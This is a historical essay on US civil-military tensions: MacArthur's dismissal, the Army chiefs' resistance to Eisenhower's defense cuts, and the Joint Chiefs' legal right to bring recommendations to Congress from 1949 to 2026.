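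MacArthur refused to accept anything short of victory. In December 1950 he told General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, that if the Chinese kept attacking he wanted to bomb China, blockade its coast and use Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese civil war and held out on Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. But in July he had agreed that Nationalist troops should stay out of Korea, where they would be "an albatross around our neck for months", according to the chiefs' official history, Schnabel and Watson's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1998).

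The chiefs found MacArthur hard to command. Their chairman, Omar Bradley, had graduated from West Point 12 years after him, and Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force had been a cadet when MacArthur ran the academy. Schnabel and Watson write that the chiefs seldom gave him a decisive order and worded their directives to avoid offending him.

### Statements from Tokyo

MacArthur first angered Truman over Taiwan. In August 1950 he sent the Veterans of Foreign Wars a convention message attacking "those who advocate appeasement and defeatism in the Pacific", while the administration was assuring the United Nations that it had no designs on the island. Truman ordered MacArthur to withdraw the message, though a magazine had already gone to press with it. Truman considered giving the Korean command to Bradley, but didn't want to hurt MacArthur with what would look like a demotion.

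After the Chinese attack, MacArthur publicly blamed the limits on his operations, which he called "an enormous handicap, without precedent in military history". On December 5, 1950, Truman responded by ordering all executive branch officials to clear public statements on foreign policy with the State Department and those on military policy with the Defense Department. He also ordered commanders overseas to stop communicating directly with American newspapers and magazines on either subject. Everyone understood that Truman meant MacArthur. The order did not mention letters to members of Congress, and MacArthur's aide Courtney Whitney advised him that it did not cover correspondence.

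For two months MacArthur pressed his plans only through official channels, as a commander was free to do. Then he broke the order twice, in statements to the press on February 13 and March 7, 1951. Washington let both pass, partly because General Matthew Ridgway, who led the troops in Korea under MacArthur, was pushing the Chinese back.

Ridgway's success gave Truman an opening to negotiate. On March 20 the chiefs told MacArthur the president would soon announce that the United Nations was ready to discuss a settlement. Four days later, while diplomats were still clearing the text with allied governments, MacArthur issued his own offer to meet the enemy commander in the field. He belittled China's military power and warned that an attack on its coast and bases would bring "the risk of imminent military collapse".

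Alarmed allies asked whether American policy had changed. MacArthur later called the statement a routine communiqué and said he had twice before called on the enemy to surrender without complaint from Washington. But this time he knew the president was about to make his own offer. Truman had the chiefs remind MacArthur of the December order and, for the moment, did nothing more.

### The Martin letter and the dismissal

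Joseph Martin of Massachusetts, the House minority leader, wanted to use Nationalist troops against China. On March 8 he wrote to MacArthur to ask if he agreed. MacArthur replied on March 20, the same day the chiefs told him about the coming peace offer. In the *Message from Douglas MacArthur to Joseph Martin* (1951), he complained that his forces were fighting "Europe's war with arms while the diplomats there still fight it with words". He ended, "As you point out, we must win. There is no substitute for victory."

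Martin read the letter aloud on the House floor on April 5. MacArthur later protested that Martin had not consulted him, though he had not marked the letter confidential. He told senators he had thought the letter so routine that he could scarcely remember it.

Truman met four advisers the next morning. Averell Harriman, his special assistant, wanted MacArthur relieved at once. George Marshall, a five-star general who had succeeded Louis Johnson as defense secretary, asked for more time and worried about how Congress would treat the military budget. The official histories differ on what Bradley advised. Schnabel and Watson write that he advised against immediate relief. The Army's history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Relief of MacArthur*, says he thought MacArthur deserved relief for insubordination but wanted to talk to Collins first.

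Secretary of State Dean Acheson favored relieving MacArthur but warned Truman that it would mean "the biggest fight of your administration". Acheson thought Truman could get through it only if all his military and civilian advisers supported him after careful thought. Truman had already decided to relieve MacArthur because of the general's March 24 statement, but he kept this to himself and let his advisers reach their own conclusion.

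On Sunday, April 8, the chiefs told Marshall one by one that, from a military point of view, MacArthur should go. They wanted a commander they could rely on, and they feared that if he stayed, much of the public would think civilians no longer controlled the military. Three days earlier, they had approved a draft order that would let him attack air bases in Manchuria if the enemy launched a major air attack, but they hid it from him because they feared he would act on it too soon.

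Truman relieved MacArthur of all his commands on April 11. In a statement printed by the Truman Library (1951), he said MacArthur was "unable to give his wholehearted support" to American and United Nations policy. The White House published five documents to justify the decision, including the letter to Martin.

Truman had wanted the secretary of the Army to tell MacArthur in person. A communications failure delayed the message, and then the White House heard that the *Chicago Tribune* had the story, so it called reporters in at one in the morning. An aide to MacArthur heard the news on the radio and told MacArthur's wife, who told him.

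### A speech to both houses

The country was furious with Truman. American Heritage reports that 125,000 telegrams and letters reached Washington within 48 hours, and the White House admitted that they ran 20 to 1 against him. Republican leaders met on the morning of the dismissal and decided to demand an investigation and invite MacArthur to address Congress. The Democrats, who controlled both chambers, gave in within two days. The only concession they won was that the event would be called a "joint meeting" instead of a joint session.

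Some 30 million people tuned in to MacArthur's speech on April 19. He asked for four measures: a tighter economic blockade of China, a naval blockade, freedom to fly reconnaissance over Manchuria and the Chinese coast, and freedom for the Nationalists to fight. American Heritage says he also called for bombing Manchuria. He had asked for air attacks in December, but the four measures Schnabel and Watson list include reconnaissance and not bombing.

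MacArthur then said that the Joint Chiefs had shared his views, and Republicans rose to applaud. If he was right, a civilian president had overruled the whole military leadership during a war. Congress could not reinstate MacArthur or order an attack on China, but it could make Truman's policy very hard to sustain. For that, MacArthur needed the chiefs to confirm his claim.

### Russell's hearings

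Senator Richard Russell, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the inquiry, which the Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees held jointly from May 3 to June 27. Republicans wanted open hearings and Democrats wanted them closed. Russell compromised by keeping reporters out but giving them a censored transcript every 30 minutes, as the Senate history *Constitutional Crisis Averted* describes. Navy admiral Arthur Davis decided what to cut.

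Russell won praise from both sides for his fairness. The Freeman, a pro-MacArthur magazine, said that he had kept a "judicial attitude" throughout and that the 26 senators included "some of the ablest men in our government."

The chiefs prepared carefully for the hearings. Colonel E. F. Cress, who worked for their strategy committee, warned them to expect attacks on their integrity. He advised them to agree on an approach and then go into seclusion until they could testify without notes, because any document they used would lead senators to ask for more.

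MacArthur testified first, for three days. He did not dispute the president's right to remove him, but denied that he had done anything improper. He said that, as far as he knew, his position and that of the Joint Chiefs were "practically identical". He cited as evidence a memorandum of January 12, 1951, in which the chiefs had listed 16 possible measures against China, including the four he had proposed. Russell helped his case by calling the measures "recommendations" and suggesting that someone must have vetoed them. MacArthur agreed, though he admitted that he did not know what had happened to the memorandum after it reached Marshall.

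MacArthur also cited the terms for a cease-fire. In March the chiefs had opposed any settlement that would give Taiwan to Communist China or admit Communist China to the United Nations, and he understood that Marshall had overruled them.

Marshall testified next and denied overruling anyone. He said American policy still opposed both concessions, and the administration had agreed only to let other countries raise them in negotiations. He explained that the chiefs had written the January memorandum when American forces might have had to evacuate Korea, and that the 16 measures were tentative. By the time MacArthur cited them, Ridgway's advance had ended the emergency.

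The chiefs testified after Marshall and supported him. Bradley said they believed MacArthur's strategy would mean fighting the "wrong war, in the wrong place, at the wrong time", and against the wrong enemy. Collins testified that the president was entitled to a field commander "more in sympathy with the basic policies", and that MacArthur had ignored the order to clear his statements. None of the witnesses accused MacArthur of insubordination, the word Truman later used in his memoirs. Bradley conceded that there was little evidence that MacArthur had ever failed to carry out a direct order from the chiefs.

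MacArthur had based his case on the claim that the chiefs agreed with him, and they were about to testify themselves. If he had relied on his own judgment alone, senators would have had to choose between a famous general and an unpopular president. Denials from civilians would have counted for little, since many Americans believed that Acheson was a dupe of the Soviet Union. Bradley, who in 1949 had accused the admirals of "open rebellion", was much harder to discount. Truman had also got the chiefs' agreement before he fired MacArthur, so they were defending a decision they shared.

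Truman needed his generals to vouch for him, which was an awkward way to uphold civilian control. American Heritage argues that he was partly to blame because he had weakened civilian authority by using celebrated generals, including MacArthur, to defend his policies. If the chiefs had sided with MacArthur, Truman would still have had the right to fire him but might not have won the argument.

### What the censors cut

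The most damaging testimony stayed secret until the 1970s. The historian H. W. Brands describes it in the Smithsonian magazine article *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*.

MacArthur had assured the senators that the Air Force could take on China and still hold off the Soviet Union. Vandenberg told them privately that he ran a "shoestring air force". The war in Korea was already using 80 to 85 percent of U.S. tactical air capacity, the aircraft that supported troops in battle. He said even four times as many air groups would be "a drop in the bucket" over an area as vast as China. Bradley estimated that the Soviet Union had 35 divisions in the Far East, about 500,000 men with their supporting troops, and some 85 submarines near Korea. If the Soviets joined the war, the United States might struggle to supply its army in Korea, or even to evacuate it.

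The witnesses also disputed MacArthur's complaint that he alone had to fight a limited war. Chinese aircraft had not attacked American front-line troops, the ports that supplied them or the bases in Japan. "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves," Bradley said. Marshall explained that American trucks could move freely by day while the Chinese had to travel at night, and that American planes stood wingtip to wingtip on a few airfields.

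Collins gave an example from the winter retreat. MacArthur first asked to bomb across the border when one of his corps was about to escape by sea from the port of Hungnam. Collins had been "dreadfully afraid" that bombing would bring Soviet planes into the war while the troops were crowded onto commercial ships.

Marshall and Bradley had little faith in Chiang's army either. Marshall feared that Communist agents had infiltrated it, and Bradley called its leadership, equipment and training poor.

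All these men were defending a policy they had helped to make, and nobody could test their predictions about Soviet intervention. But China was in fact limiting its use of air power, and MacArthur's plan would work only if China continued to do so after he attacked it, or if American forces could cope when it stopped. The chiefs also knew how many aircraft the country had for its commitments elsewhere, while MacArthur was responsible only for the Far East.

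The hearings ended without a verdict. Russell and Tom Connally of Texas, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, steered the members toward a bland statement of national unity that mentioned MacArthur once. The Soviet Union had just suggested an armistice, and the chairmen wanted to end the quarrel.

Brands believes that the secret testimony turned Republican senators, including Alexander Wiley and Styles Bridges, away from MacArthur, though they never said so in public, but other evidence makes this doubtful. According to the Army's history, the committee concluded that there had been "no serious disagreement" between MacArthur and the chiefs on strategy in Korea. The committee as a whole reached no such conclusion. The statement more likely comes from the U.S. Senate's *Individual Views of Certain Members of the Joint Committee on Armed Services* (1951), because the Army's history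 names only Russell and eight Republicans, including Wiley and Bridges, out of the 26 senators. If Wiley and Bridges signed the *Individual Views*, they were still repeating MacArthur's main claim after hearing the chiefs reject it.

Either way, MacArthur's political prospects faded. When Republicans chose a general for president in 1952, they chose Dwight Eisenhower.

### The case for MacArthur

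The letter to Martin is the easiest of MacArthur's actions to defend. A leader of the House had asked for his opinion, and he gave it. That would have satisfied Coolidge's rule of 1926 that officers could answer when asked but should not volunteer to influence legislation. The Army's history calls the letter "relatively mild" and finds nothing new in it. MacArthur also wrote it before the chiefs reminded him of the December order, which did not clearly cover private letters to legislators.

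MacArthur's claim to have the chiefs' support also had some basis. In July 1950 they had recommended letting the Nationalists strike at invasion forces gathering on the mainland. In January 1951 they had listed his measures as possibilities, and in April they were ready to bomb Manchuria under certain conditions. But MacArthur wrongly treated plans for an emergency as advice on how to win. Time's *MACARTHUR V. TRUMAN* argued in his defense that his view was firm and well known, while the president's advisers were still debating theirs.

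Martin led the opposition party and was plainly looking for support against the president's policy. MacArthur gave it to him in wartime and did not ask him to keep it private. That was imprudent, but if MacArthur had done nothing else, firing him for it would have looked much like punishing Admiral Denfeld for his testimony.

The March 24 statement is much harder to excuse. No legislator had asked for it. Four days after learning that the president was about to offer talks, MacArthur addressed it to a foreign enemy and threatened a wider war that the president had rejected. Truman later said that he fired MacArthur "because he wouldn't respect the authority of the President", according to Air Force Magazine's *MacArthur Warns* (2015). The March 24 statement alone gave him sufficient grounds. The White House also published the Martin letter as part of its case, which warned other officers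 that a private answer to a member of Congress could be held against them.

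## Army chiefs against Eisenhower's defense cuts, 1953–1959

General Matthew Ridgway, who had succeeded MacArthur in the Far East, became Army chief of staff in August 1953. He soon disagreed with President Dwight Eisenhower, a former Army chief of staff who wanted a much smaller Army. Over the next six years Ridgway, his successor Maxwell Taylor and the Army's head of research, James Gavin, each told Congress that the cuts were dangerous.

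### The New Look

Eisenhower feared that military spending could wreck the economy it was meant to protect. He expected the Cold War to last for decades, so he wanted forces the country could afford "for the long haul." An official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1986) describes his policy, the New Look, as emphasizing retaliatory striking power, mostly atomic, at the expense of conventional forces. Allies would supply most of the soldiers for local wars, and the threat of nuclear attack, known as massive retaliation, would deter the Soviet Union.

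Eisenhower approved the policy in October 1953. It would shrink the Army from 1,481,000 soldiers to 1,000,000 and from 20 divisions to 14 (Parker 1994, *The Colonels' Revolt*, a Naval War College paper by an Army major). The Air Force would gain 35,000 people and 22 wings (Bailey 1998, *The Revolt of the Generals*, a history thesis). Ridgway calculated that 76 percent of the proposed savings would come from the Army's budget. He told Defense Secretary Charles Wilson that losing 500,000 soldiers and a large part of its $16.9 billion budget would seriously weaken the Army.

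In his January 1956 budget, Eisenhower counted 19 Army divisions, one more than the year before, though the Army would gain only 200 people. Some of these were divisions only on paper. Gavin complained of "Wilson divisions", which combined troops stationed as far apart as Alaska and Florida and so hid the loss of soldiers.

### A unanimous recommendation

Eisenhower replaced all the Joint Chiefs in 1953. According to The National Interest's *How Eisenhower Reshaped the Joint Chiefs and U.S. Military Strategy* (2024), he made the appointments provisional so he could first check that the nominees supported his plans. Wilson had recommended a different general for the Army, but Eisenhower chose Ridgway, whom he respected and expected to agree with him. The new chairman was Admiral Arthur Radford, who had condemned the "atomic blitz" before Congress in 1949 but now became the New Look's most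 loyal defender in uniform.

The chiefs first proposed keeping an Army of about 1.5 million. Eisenhower asked for something cheaper, and Radford agreed that deeper cuts were possible if commanders could use nuclear weapons whenever doing so was to their advantage. TIME reported that Eisenhower did not want split recommendations, so in December Ridgway and Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, signed the resulting plan with reservations. Both then went to the White House to object to the plan's emphasis on air power.

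On January 7, 1954, Eisenhower told Congress in his State of the Union address that the chiefs had "unanimously recommended" his defense program. Ridgway felt betrayed, because he had accepted it only on certain assumptions. Unlike Truman, whose chiefs had agreed with him about MacArthur, Eisenhower did not quite have the support he claimed, and any member of Congress could find that out by questioning Ridgway.

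Within weeks, Senator Burnet Maybank, a South Carolina Democrat, asked Ridgway whether he was satisfied with the new budget. Ridgway hesitated, then said that a career officer who receives a decision from proper authority "accepts that decision as a sound one" and does his utmost to carry it out. But he added that the country should have more power on land. According to TIME, no other senior officer had yet questioned the policy in public.

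Ridgway was blunter in early 1955, when a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the cuts would affect the country's safety. "I think it does, sir," he answered. Eisenhower took this calmly. According to TIME, he told reporters that Congress had asked for Ridgway's personal convictions and "naturally, he had to express them", but he called Ridgway's responsibility for defense "special", which implied that his own was broader.

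Ridgway had more success inside the administration. In 1954, when France wanted American help to save its garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, his staff calculated that intervention would take at least 10 divisions and achieve a stalemate at best. Radford objected to the study, but Ridgway presented it to Eisenhower, who decided not to intervene. The Army then pointed out that nuclear weapons had been no use in Indochina, and defenders of the New Look replied that the country could not have afforded 10 divisions there anyway.

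### How Eisenhower replied to Ridgway

The White House also argued its case in public. In January 1955 it published an exchange of letters in which Wilson asked Eisenhower to explain his decisions on troop numbers, and Eisenhower did. *Diary Entry by the President's Press Secretary (Hagerty)* records that Eisenhower himself chose this way of presenting his reasons and suggested what Wilson should ask. An aide then drafted the letter and telephoned Wilson to tell him about it. Parker, however, treats Wilson's letter as a genuine request.

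Wilson also ordered officials to submit news on defense subjects to his office three days before releasing it. TIME reported that after the order, Ridgway, Carney and Gavin all refused to see Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times*.

Ridgway left office at the end of June 1955, when his two-year term expired. According to Parker, the White House decided not to offer him the customary second term, and Ridgway, who had turned 60 that March, said he had always planned to retire that year. These explanations can both be true, and Ridgway suspected that his superiors were relieved. Parker's version is more convincing than accounts that say he resigned in protest or that Eisenhower forced him out.

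In a farewell letter to Wilson dated June 27, Ridgway criticized the reliance on long-range bombers and argued that nuclear weapons alone could neither prevent a war nor win one. Wilson classified the letter, but someone leaked it and the press printed it in full. In January 1956 Ridgway published his own account in the *Saturday Evening Post* and complained of pressure to conform to a "preconceived politico-military party line".

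Eisenhower denied that politics had shaped the budget and reminded reporters of his military record. If he had followed all the military advice he had received since 1940, he said, "there never would have been a plan for crossing" the English Channel. No other president in this period could have answered a general that way. Eisenhower knew this and wrote to a friend that he shuddered to think what would happen when a president without a military background had to judge the services' demands.

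### The colonels' leaks of 1956

Eisenhower and Wilson chose Ridgway's successor, Maxwell Taylor, more carefully. Wilson questioned Taylor at length about whether he would carry out civilian orders he disagreed with, and Eisenhower asked him about it again on February 24, 1955. After Taylor accepted, Wilson told him that the chiefs should avoid embarrassing recommendations and any impression of disunity, including before Congress. Senators now ask nominees to promise that they will give Congress their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's.

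Taylor passed the interviews, but he inherited a staff that wanted to keep fighting the cuts. A group of colonels had been meeting after hours in private homes to plan a campaign for the Army. On a speaking tour in late 1955, Colonel Donovan Yeuell talked Taylor into supporting it. Taylor warned that if the colonels went too far, they would be on their own. In January 1956 he made them an official staff section, the Coordination Group, under Brigadier General William Westmoreland.

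At first the group mostly wrote speeches for Taylor that praised the other services and quoted Eisenhower. But the Air Force was lobbying too. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, told a Senate subcommittee that spring that the Soviet Union might be overtaking them. The chairman, Stuart Symington, had been the first secretary of the Air Force, and the subcommittee had given LeMay its questions in advance.

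The colonels decided to attack the idea that air power could win wars. In May they gave friendly reporters staff papers, including one called "A Decade of Insecurity Through Airpower". Air Force officers answered with leaks of their own, and on May 21 the *New York Times* reported their claim that the Army's Nike missile was unfit to defend the country.

That afternoon Wilson assembled the chiefs in front of the Pentagon press corps. When a reporter asked Taylor why some colonels were distributing papers that contradicted approved policy, he replied, "I would like to know who the Colonels are." He also said there was "no mutiny or revolt in the Army". While Taylor spoke, Westmoreland was reassigning the colonels and sealing their files. One of the colonels angrily told a reporter that he had not leaked anything, then gave the reporter two more documents.

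Two days later Eisenhower said publicly that officers should argue for their views, and that he would be frightened if they did not, but that they had to support his decision once he had made it. In private he wanted to punish the leakers. On May 24 he heard Taylor's case for preparing for small wars and rejected it. He thought it "fatuous" to imagine the two superpowers fighting to the death without nuclear weapons, and he told Taylor that in the first year of a war between them the Army would mainly keep order at home. Two weeks later Taylor made the same argument in a speech to the Army War College.

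In the best-known account of the affair, the journalist David Halberstam writes that Taylor sacrificed the colonels to save himself. Parker followed their later careers and found little lasting damage. William DePuy became a four-star general, and Yeuell went on to the War College and a good command. New officers took over the Coordination Group's desks and duties.

Colonel John Nickerson, an officer outside the group, received harsher treatment when he took up the Army's claim to a longer-range missile. By 1957 he faced a court-martial, and TIME's *The Nickerson Case* reported talk of a new Billy Mitchell. His lawyer, a former law partner of an Alabama senator, hinted that he would question Wilson at the trial.

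The most effective leak of 1956 came in July, after the colonels had gone, when the *New York Times* revealed that Radford wanted to cut the armed forces from 2.8 million people to 2 million. Taylor was already fighting the plan inside the Pentagon because it would have left only small atomic units in Europe and Asia. West Germany sent a representative to Washington, who stayed until Wilson assured him that American troops would remain. Radford withdrew the proposal, which West Germany had done more than Congress to defeat.

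### Gavin and Taylor before Johnson's subcommittee

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Senate's Preparedness Subcommittee then opened hearings under Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader. Gavin had a grievance to bring to the hearings because, he said, the Joint Chiefs had ordered him not to launch an Army satellite in 1956.

In December 1957, Lieutenant General James Gavin told a Senate subcommittee that a unified staff should replace the Joint Chiefs because the chiefs blocked one another to protect their own services. He also announced that he would retire, and the subcommittee called him back to try to change his mind. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army chief of staff, reprimanded him for proposing the unified staff.

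Gavin's critics said he was bargaining for promotion. The Army offered him a fourth star and command of the Seventh Army in Germany, but he declined. He said he would first have had to stay in Washington "to defend a budget I could not agree to", and he thought the offer was meant to keep him quiet. His refusal is good evidence for his account. He retired in early 1958 and published a book the same year.

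Taylor stayed in his post and tried to change the policy. Officials at the Defense and State departments refused to clear an article he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* in 1956. He also kept losing the argument over troop numbers. In 1957 he asked for 925,000 soldiers and won 900,000, but the Defense Department then reduced the figure to 870,000.

Senator Lyndon Johnson's subcommittee gave General Maxwell Taylor, the Army chief of staff, a public platform in early 1959. The chiefs had failed to agree on the budget for fiscal year 1960, and only their new chairman, Nathan Twining of the Air Force, had signed it. The subcommittee questioned them under oath and had them submit their reservations in writing. "The trend of relative military strength is against us," Taylor testified in February. Eisenhower considered a formal reprimand but feared it would make Taylor a martyr. In May he complained to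 the National Security Council that every officer should support a final decision after having a chance to state his view.

According to the Office of the Historian, Eisenhower told Republican leaders in January 1958 that he wanted Congress to centralize authority in the defense secretary. That year he also attacked the service chiefs' legal right to take recommendations to Congress.

The hearings brought the Army sympathy but little else. According to Bailey, Congress imposed cuts on the Army and raised bomber production. By Gavin's account, a committee would ask whether the Army could accept a cut, and the Army would say no. The committee would then ask where the Army would cut if it had to, make those cuts and thank the Army for suggesting them. Extra money might not have helped much, since a president could decline to spend it, as the Truman administration had shown with the Navy's carrier.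 By the end of the decade, the Army was getting about 10 percent of the money for modernizing the forces and the Air Force about 60 percent.

Taylor retired in mid-1959, after two full terms. Bailey puts his retirement in January, but Taylor was still testifying as chief in February. Some later admirers said he had resigned in protest, as they had said of Ridgway. Taylor's book *The Uncertain Trumpet*, which described the chiefs' quarrels in detail, came out after he left, and Eisenhower was complaining about it by November.

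### Did Ridgway challenge civilian control?

The historian A. J. Bacevich argued in 1997 that the fight did lasting harm to civilian control. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *Politicizing The Military*, he rejects the idea that Ridgway was only protecting the Army's budget. On this account, relying on nuclear weapons to decide wars would leave soldiers little to do and would mean defending the country by planning to kill civilians on a huge scale. Ridgway and the Army fought the policy for 18 months, including in the press and at the Council on Foreign Relations. Bacevich thinks this struggle helped turn senior officers into political actors.

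He is probably right about the motive. Hackett's *The General and the President* (1989) also finds that Ridgway considered massive retaliation immoral as well as militarily unsound.

Ridgway defended himself by saying he gave Congress honest answers when it asked. In his view, a soldier should tell civilian leaders what troops and weapons their policy requires. If those cost too much, the leaders can change the policy or accept the risk, but they should not ask the soldier to call a smaller force adequate. This view leaves the decision with civilians, and Ridgway did carry out the cuts.

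Ridgway was less modest in practice than his rule suggested. He told Wilson that he would hold to his judgment until "purely military arguments proved me wrong". Eisenhower defended the New Look largely on economic grounds, so he could hardly ever persuade Ridgway by this standard. Ridgway also made economic arguments himself rather than leaving them to civilians. He argued that another $2 billion for the Army would not bankrupt a country whose annual output economists expected to rise from $360 billion to $500 billion.

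Still, Bacevich's charge does not fit the testimony well. Eisenhower had told Congress that his chiefs were unanimous, and Congress was entitled to learn from Ridgway that they were not. Even Eisenhower accepted that Ridgway had to answer. Parker adds that Ridgway did not openly campaign against the policy while he was chief, though friendly members of Congress made sure someone asked him the right questions. The charge better fits the colonels on the Army staff, who kept fighting a decision Eisenhower had already made and wrote papers no committee had asked for.

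### Kennedy and Flexible Response

The officers' ideas reached the White House with John F. Kennedy's election in 1960. Taylor called his alternative to massive retaliation "Flexible Response", meaning the ability to meet any threat, from guerrilla infiltration to general nuclear war, with suitable forces. It appealed to Democrats, who wanted to attack Eisenhower, a famous general, on defense without looking weak. In 1958 Kennedy, then a senator, accused Eisenhower of a "willingness to place fiscal security ahead of national security", and he later made Flexible Response a major theme of his presidential campaign. He also warned of a "missile gap". Taylor too wrote in his book that the Soviet Union was probably ahead in ballistic missiles, which turned out to be wrong.

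Kennedy made Gavin ambassador to France and brought Taylor back, first as his personal military adviser and in 1962 as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Army colonels had wanted large conventional forces with small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, and a bigger share of the missile program. But Kennedy was more interested in special forces that could fight guerrillas, and the Air Force kept most of the missiles.

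Parker thinks neither side in the 1950s debates got the war it had prepared for. In Vietnam the Army used counterinsurgency methods it disliked, alongside the kind of conventional fighting it had sworn after Korea never to repeat. Westmoreland, who had cleared out the colonels' offices in 1956, was its commander there from 1964.

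## The service chiefs' legal right to address Congress, 1949 to 2026

Ridgway and Taylor could both point out that a committee had asked for their opinions. But since August 1949, members of the Joint Chiefs have also had a legal right to bring recommendations to Congress without being asked, as long as they tell the defense secretary first. Eisenhower tried to abolish this right in 1958 and failed.

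### The clause of August 1949

The service chiefs' right to address Congress began in a 1949 law that strengthened the defense secretary. The National Security Act of 1947 had left the Army, Navy and Air Force as separate executive departments under a fairly weak secretary. It also let the civilian head of a service who disagreed with the defense secretary take a recommendation about that service to the president or the budget director, after informing the defense secretary.

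Truman signed major amendments to the act on August 10, 1949. *The Department of Defense* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 1978), a Pentagon collection of documents, prints the old and new wording together. The amendments made the three services part of a single Department of Defense and gave the secretary "direction, authority, and control" over all of it. They also replaced the passage about going to the president or the budget director with one saying that nothing in the act prevented the civilian head of a service, or a member of the Joint Chiefs, from presenting recommendations to Congress "on his own initiative, after first so informing the Secretary of Defense".

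The new clause was broader than the old one. It covered officers as well as civilians and anything relating to the Department of Defense, so an admiral could lawfully advise Congress about the Air Force's bombers. Truman signed it the day after Vinson's committee opened its hearings on the B-36.

An officer who used the clause had to inform the secretary but did not need the secretary's permission. Congress set no minimum notice, so an officer could inform the secretary and write to Congress on the same day. Only the Joint Chiefs and the civilian heads of the services had this right. MacArthur commanded a theater and was not one of the Joint Chiefs, so he could not have relied on it in 1951.

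### "Legalized insubordination"

In April 1958 Eisenhower asked Congress to strengthen the defense secretary's authority again. Vinson's committee revised his bill, and at first Eisenhower liked the result. In a May 16 *Letter to Carl Vinson, Chairman, House Committee on Armed Services* (1958), he congratulated the members and wrote that the bill seemed to deal with every major problem he had raised. He still wanted some changes and called two of them "quite important".

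Twelve days later Eisenhower was much less friendly. His *Statement by the President on the Defense Reorganization Bill* (1958) attacked three provisions that he said directly conflicted with his plan. One made the secretary control each service through its civilian head, which Eisenhower called a "legalized bottleneck". Under another, if a single member of the Joint Chiefs objected to transferring a combat function from one service to another, the secretary would have to report the transfer to Congress and wait 60 days of its session, during which Congress could block it.

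The third provision was the 1949 clause, which the committee had copied into the bill almost word for word. Eisenhower called it "legalized insubordination" and asked the House to delete it. He argued that it invited officers to defy the president and the secretary, encouraged rivalry between the services and endorsed blocking reforms. He also thought it suggested that Congress "hopes for disobedience".

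Eisenhower had good reason to worry about rivalry between the services, since Army and Air Force officers had leaked documents against each other two years earlier. But deleting the clause would not have stopped officers from leaking, because they did so without informing the secretary. Nor would it have silenced Ridgway or Gavin, who were answering questions. Eisenhower gave no example of a chief who had used the clause.

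Eisenhower was also wrong to call it "insubordination" when an officer does what a statute allows and tells the secretary beforehand. His stronger point was about disunity. A secretary has less leverage to get the chiefs to accept a compromise if any chief who loses the argument can take it to Congress.

Congress kept the clause. This suited Vinson, who had defended Congress's authority over the military after the admirals' revolt. Eisenhower signed the act on August 6 and called it "a major advance". In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Department of Defense Reorganization Act* (1958), he ordered the secretary to send him reports on changes of function before sending them to the armed services committees. He could give his secretary that order, but the 1949 clause did not require a chief to tell the president anything.

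### What Congress kept in 1986

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the next big reorganization, would have been a natural occasion to drop the right. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (1986) begins its list of aims with stronger civilian authority and better military advice to the president, the National Security Council and the defense secretary. The act strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is now the principal military adviser to all three. A chief who disagrees with the chairman can submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must present with his own.

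Congress nevertheless kept the chiefs' right to approach it directly. The right is now in section 151(f) of Title 10 of the United States Code (*Joint Chiefs of Staff*, 2024). "After first informing the Secretary of Defense", a member of the Joint Chiefs may make any recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department that he considers appropriate.

The rest of the 1986 act is good evidence that "informing" does not mean getting permission. When its drafters wanted to require approval, they did so explicitly. For example, they allowed the secretary to issue guidance for war plans only "with the approval of the President".

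Congress has amended section 151 five times since 1986 without changing this right. Three of the amendments gave it to more officers by adding the vice chairman to the Joint Chiefs in 1992, the chief of the National Guard Bureau in 2011 and the head of the Space Force in 2019. Eight officers now have the right. In 2016 Congress used the same formula for advice to the president, except that a chief who advises the president must inform both the secretary and the chairman, while a chief who writes to Congress must inform only the secretary.

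### The pledge to senators and the right to write

Section 151(f) allows a chief to speak to Congress without being asked, whereas the personal-views pledge obliges an officer to give personal views when asked. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General John D. Caine* (2026) contains a recent version of the pledge, from Caine's confirmation hearing as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in April 2025. Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the committee, read out what he described as standard questions for such nominees. He asked whether Caine agreed, when asked before the committee, "to give your personal views even if your views differ from the Administration", and whether he would testify when requested. Caine agreed to both.

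The pledge is a committee practice that no statute requires. An officer who breaks it commits no crime, though he may have to face the same senators at his next hearing. It covers more people than section 151(f) because senators also ask it of officers outside the Joint Chiefs, such as those who command forces abroad. It also covers opinions of any kind, and the officer does not have to tell the secretary before giving one. The pledge applies only when someone asks for the officer's opinion, which is easy to arrange if he has friends on the committee, as Ridgway did.

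Section 1034 of Title 10 further protects officers of every rank. It forbids anyone to restrict a service member's communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general, unless the communication is unlawful. It also forbids reprisals for protected communications, such as a bad evaluation or a blocked promotion. Stanton challenged General Meade in 1864 for writing to a senator, and an officer in Meade's position today could cite section 1034.

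### Lists of what the president left out

The law also requires senior officers to tell Congress each year what they need that the president's budget does not fund. By contrast, a 1921 law kept General Nolan from calling the Army's budget too small.

The services' lists of unfunded priorities began informally and, by some accounts, were routine by the mid-1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress declared in the defense act for fiscal year 2013 that senior officers "should" send their lists through the chairman and the defense secretary. In the act for fiscal 2017, it made the lists compulsory for the service chiefs and the combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. These officers must submit their lists to the secretary, the chairman and the armed services and appropriations committees within 10 days of the president's budget.

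An item qualifies if the budget does not fund it and the military needs it for a war plan or another requirement that the department has validated. The officer must rank the items and identify the budget line for each, so a committee can see where to add the money.

The department submitted about $134 billion in unfunded priorities for fiscal years 2020 to 2025, and the annual total rose 73 percent over that period, adjusted for inflation. For fiscal 2026 the lists totaled $53.7 billion. Individual items have ranged from about $100,000 for air defense to $1.7 billion for a destroyer.

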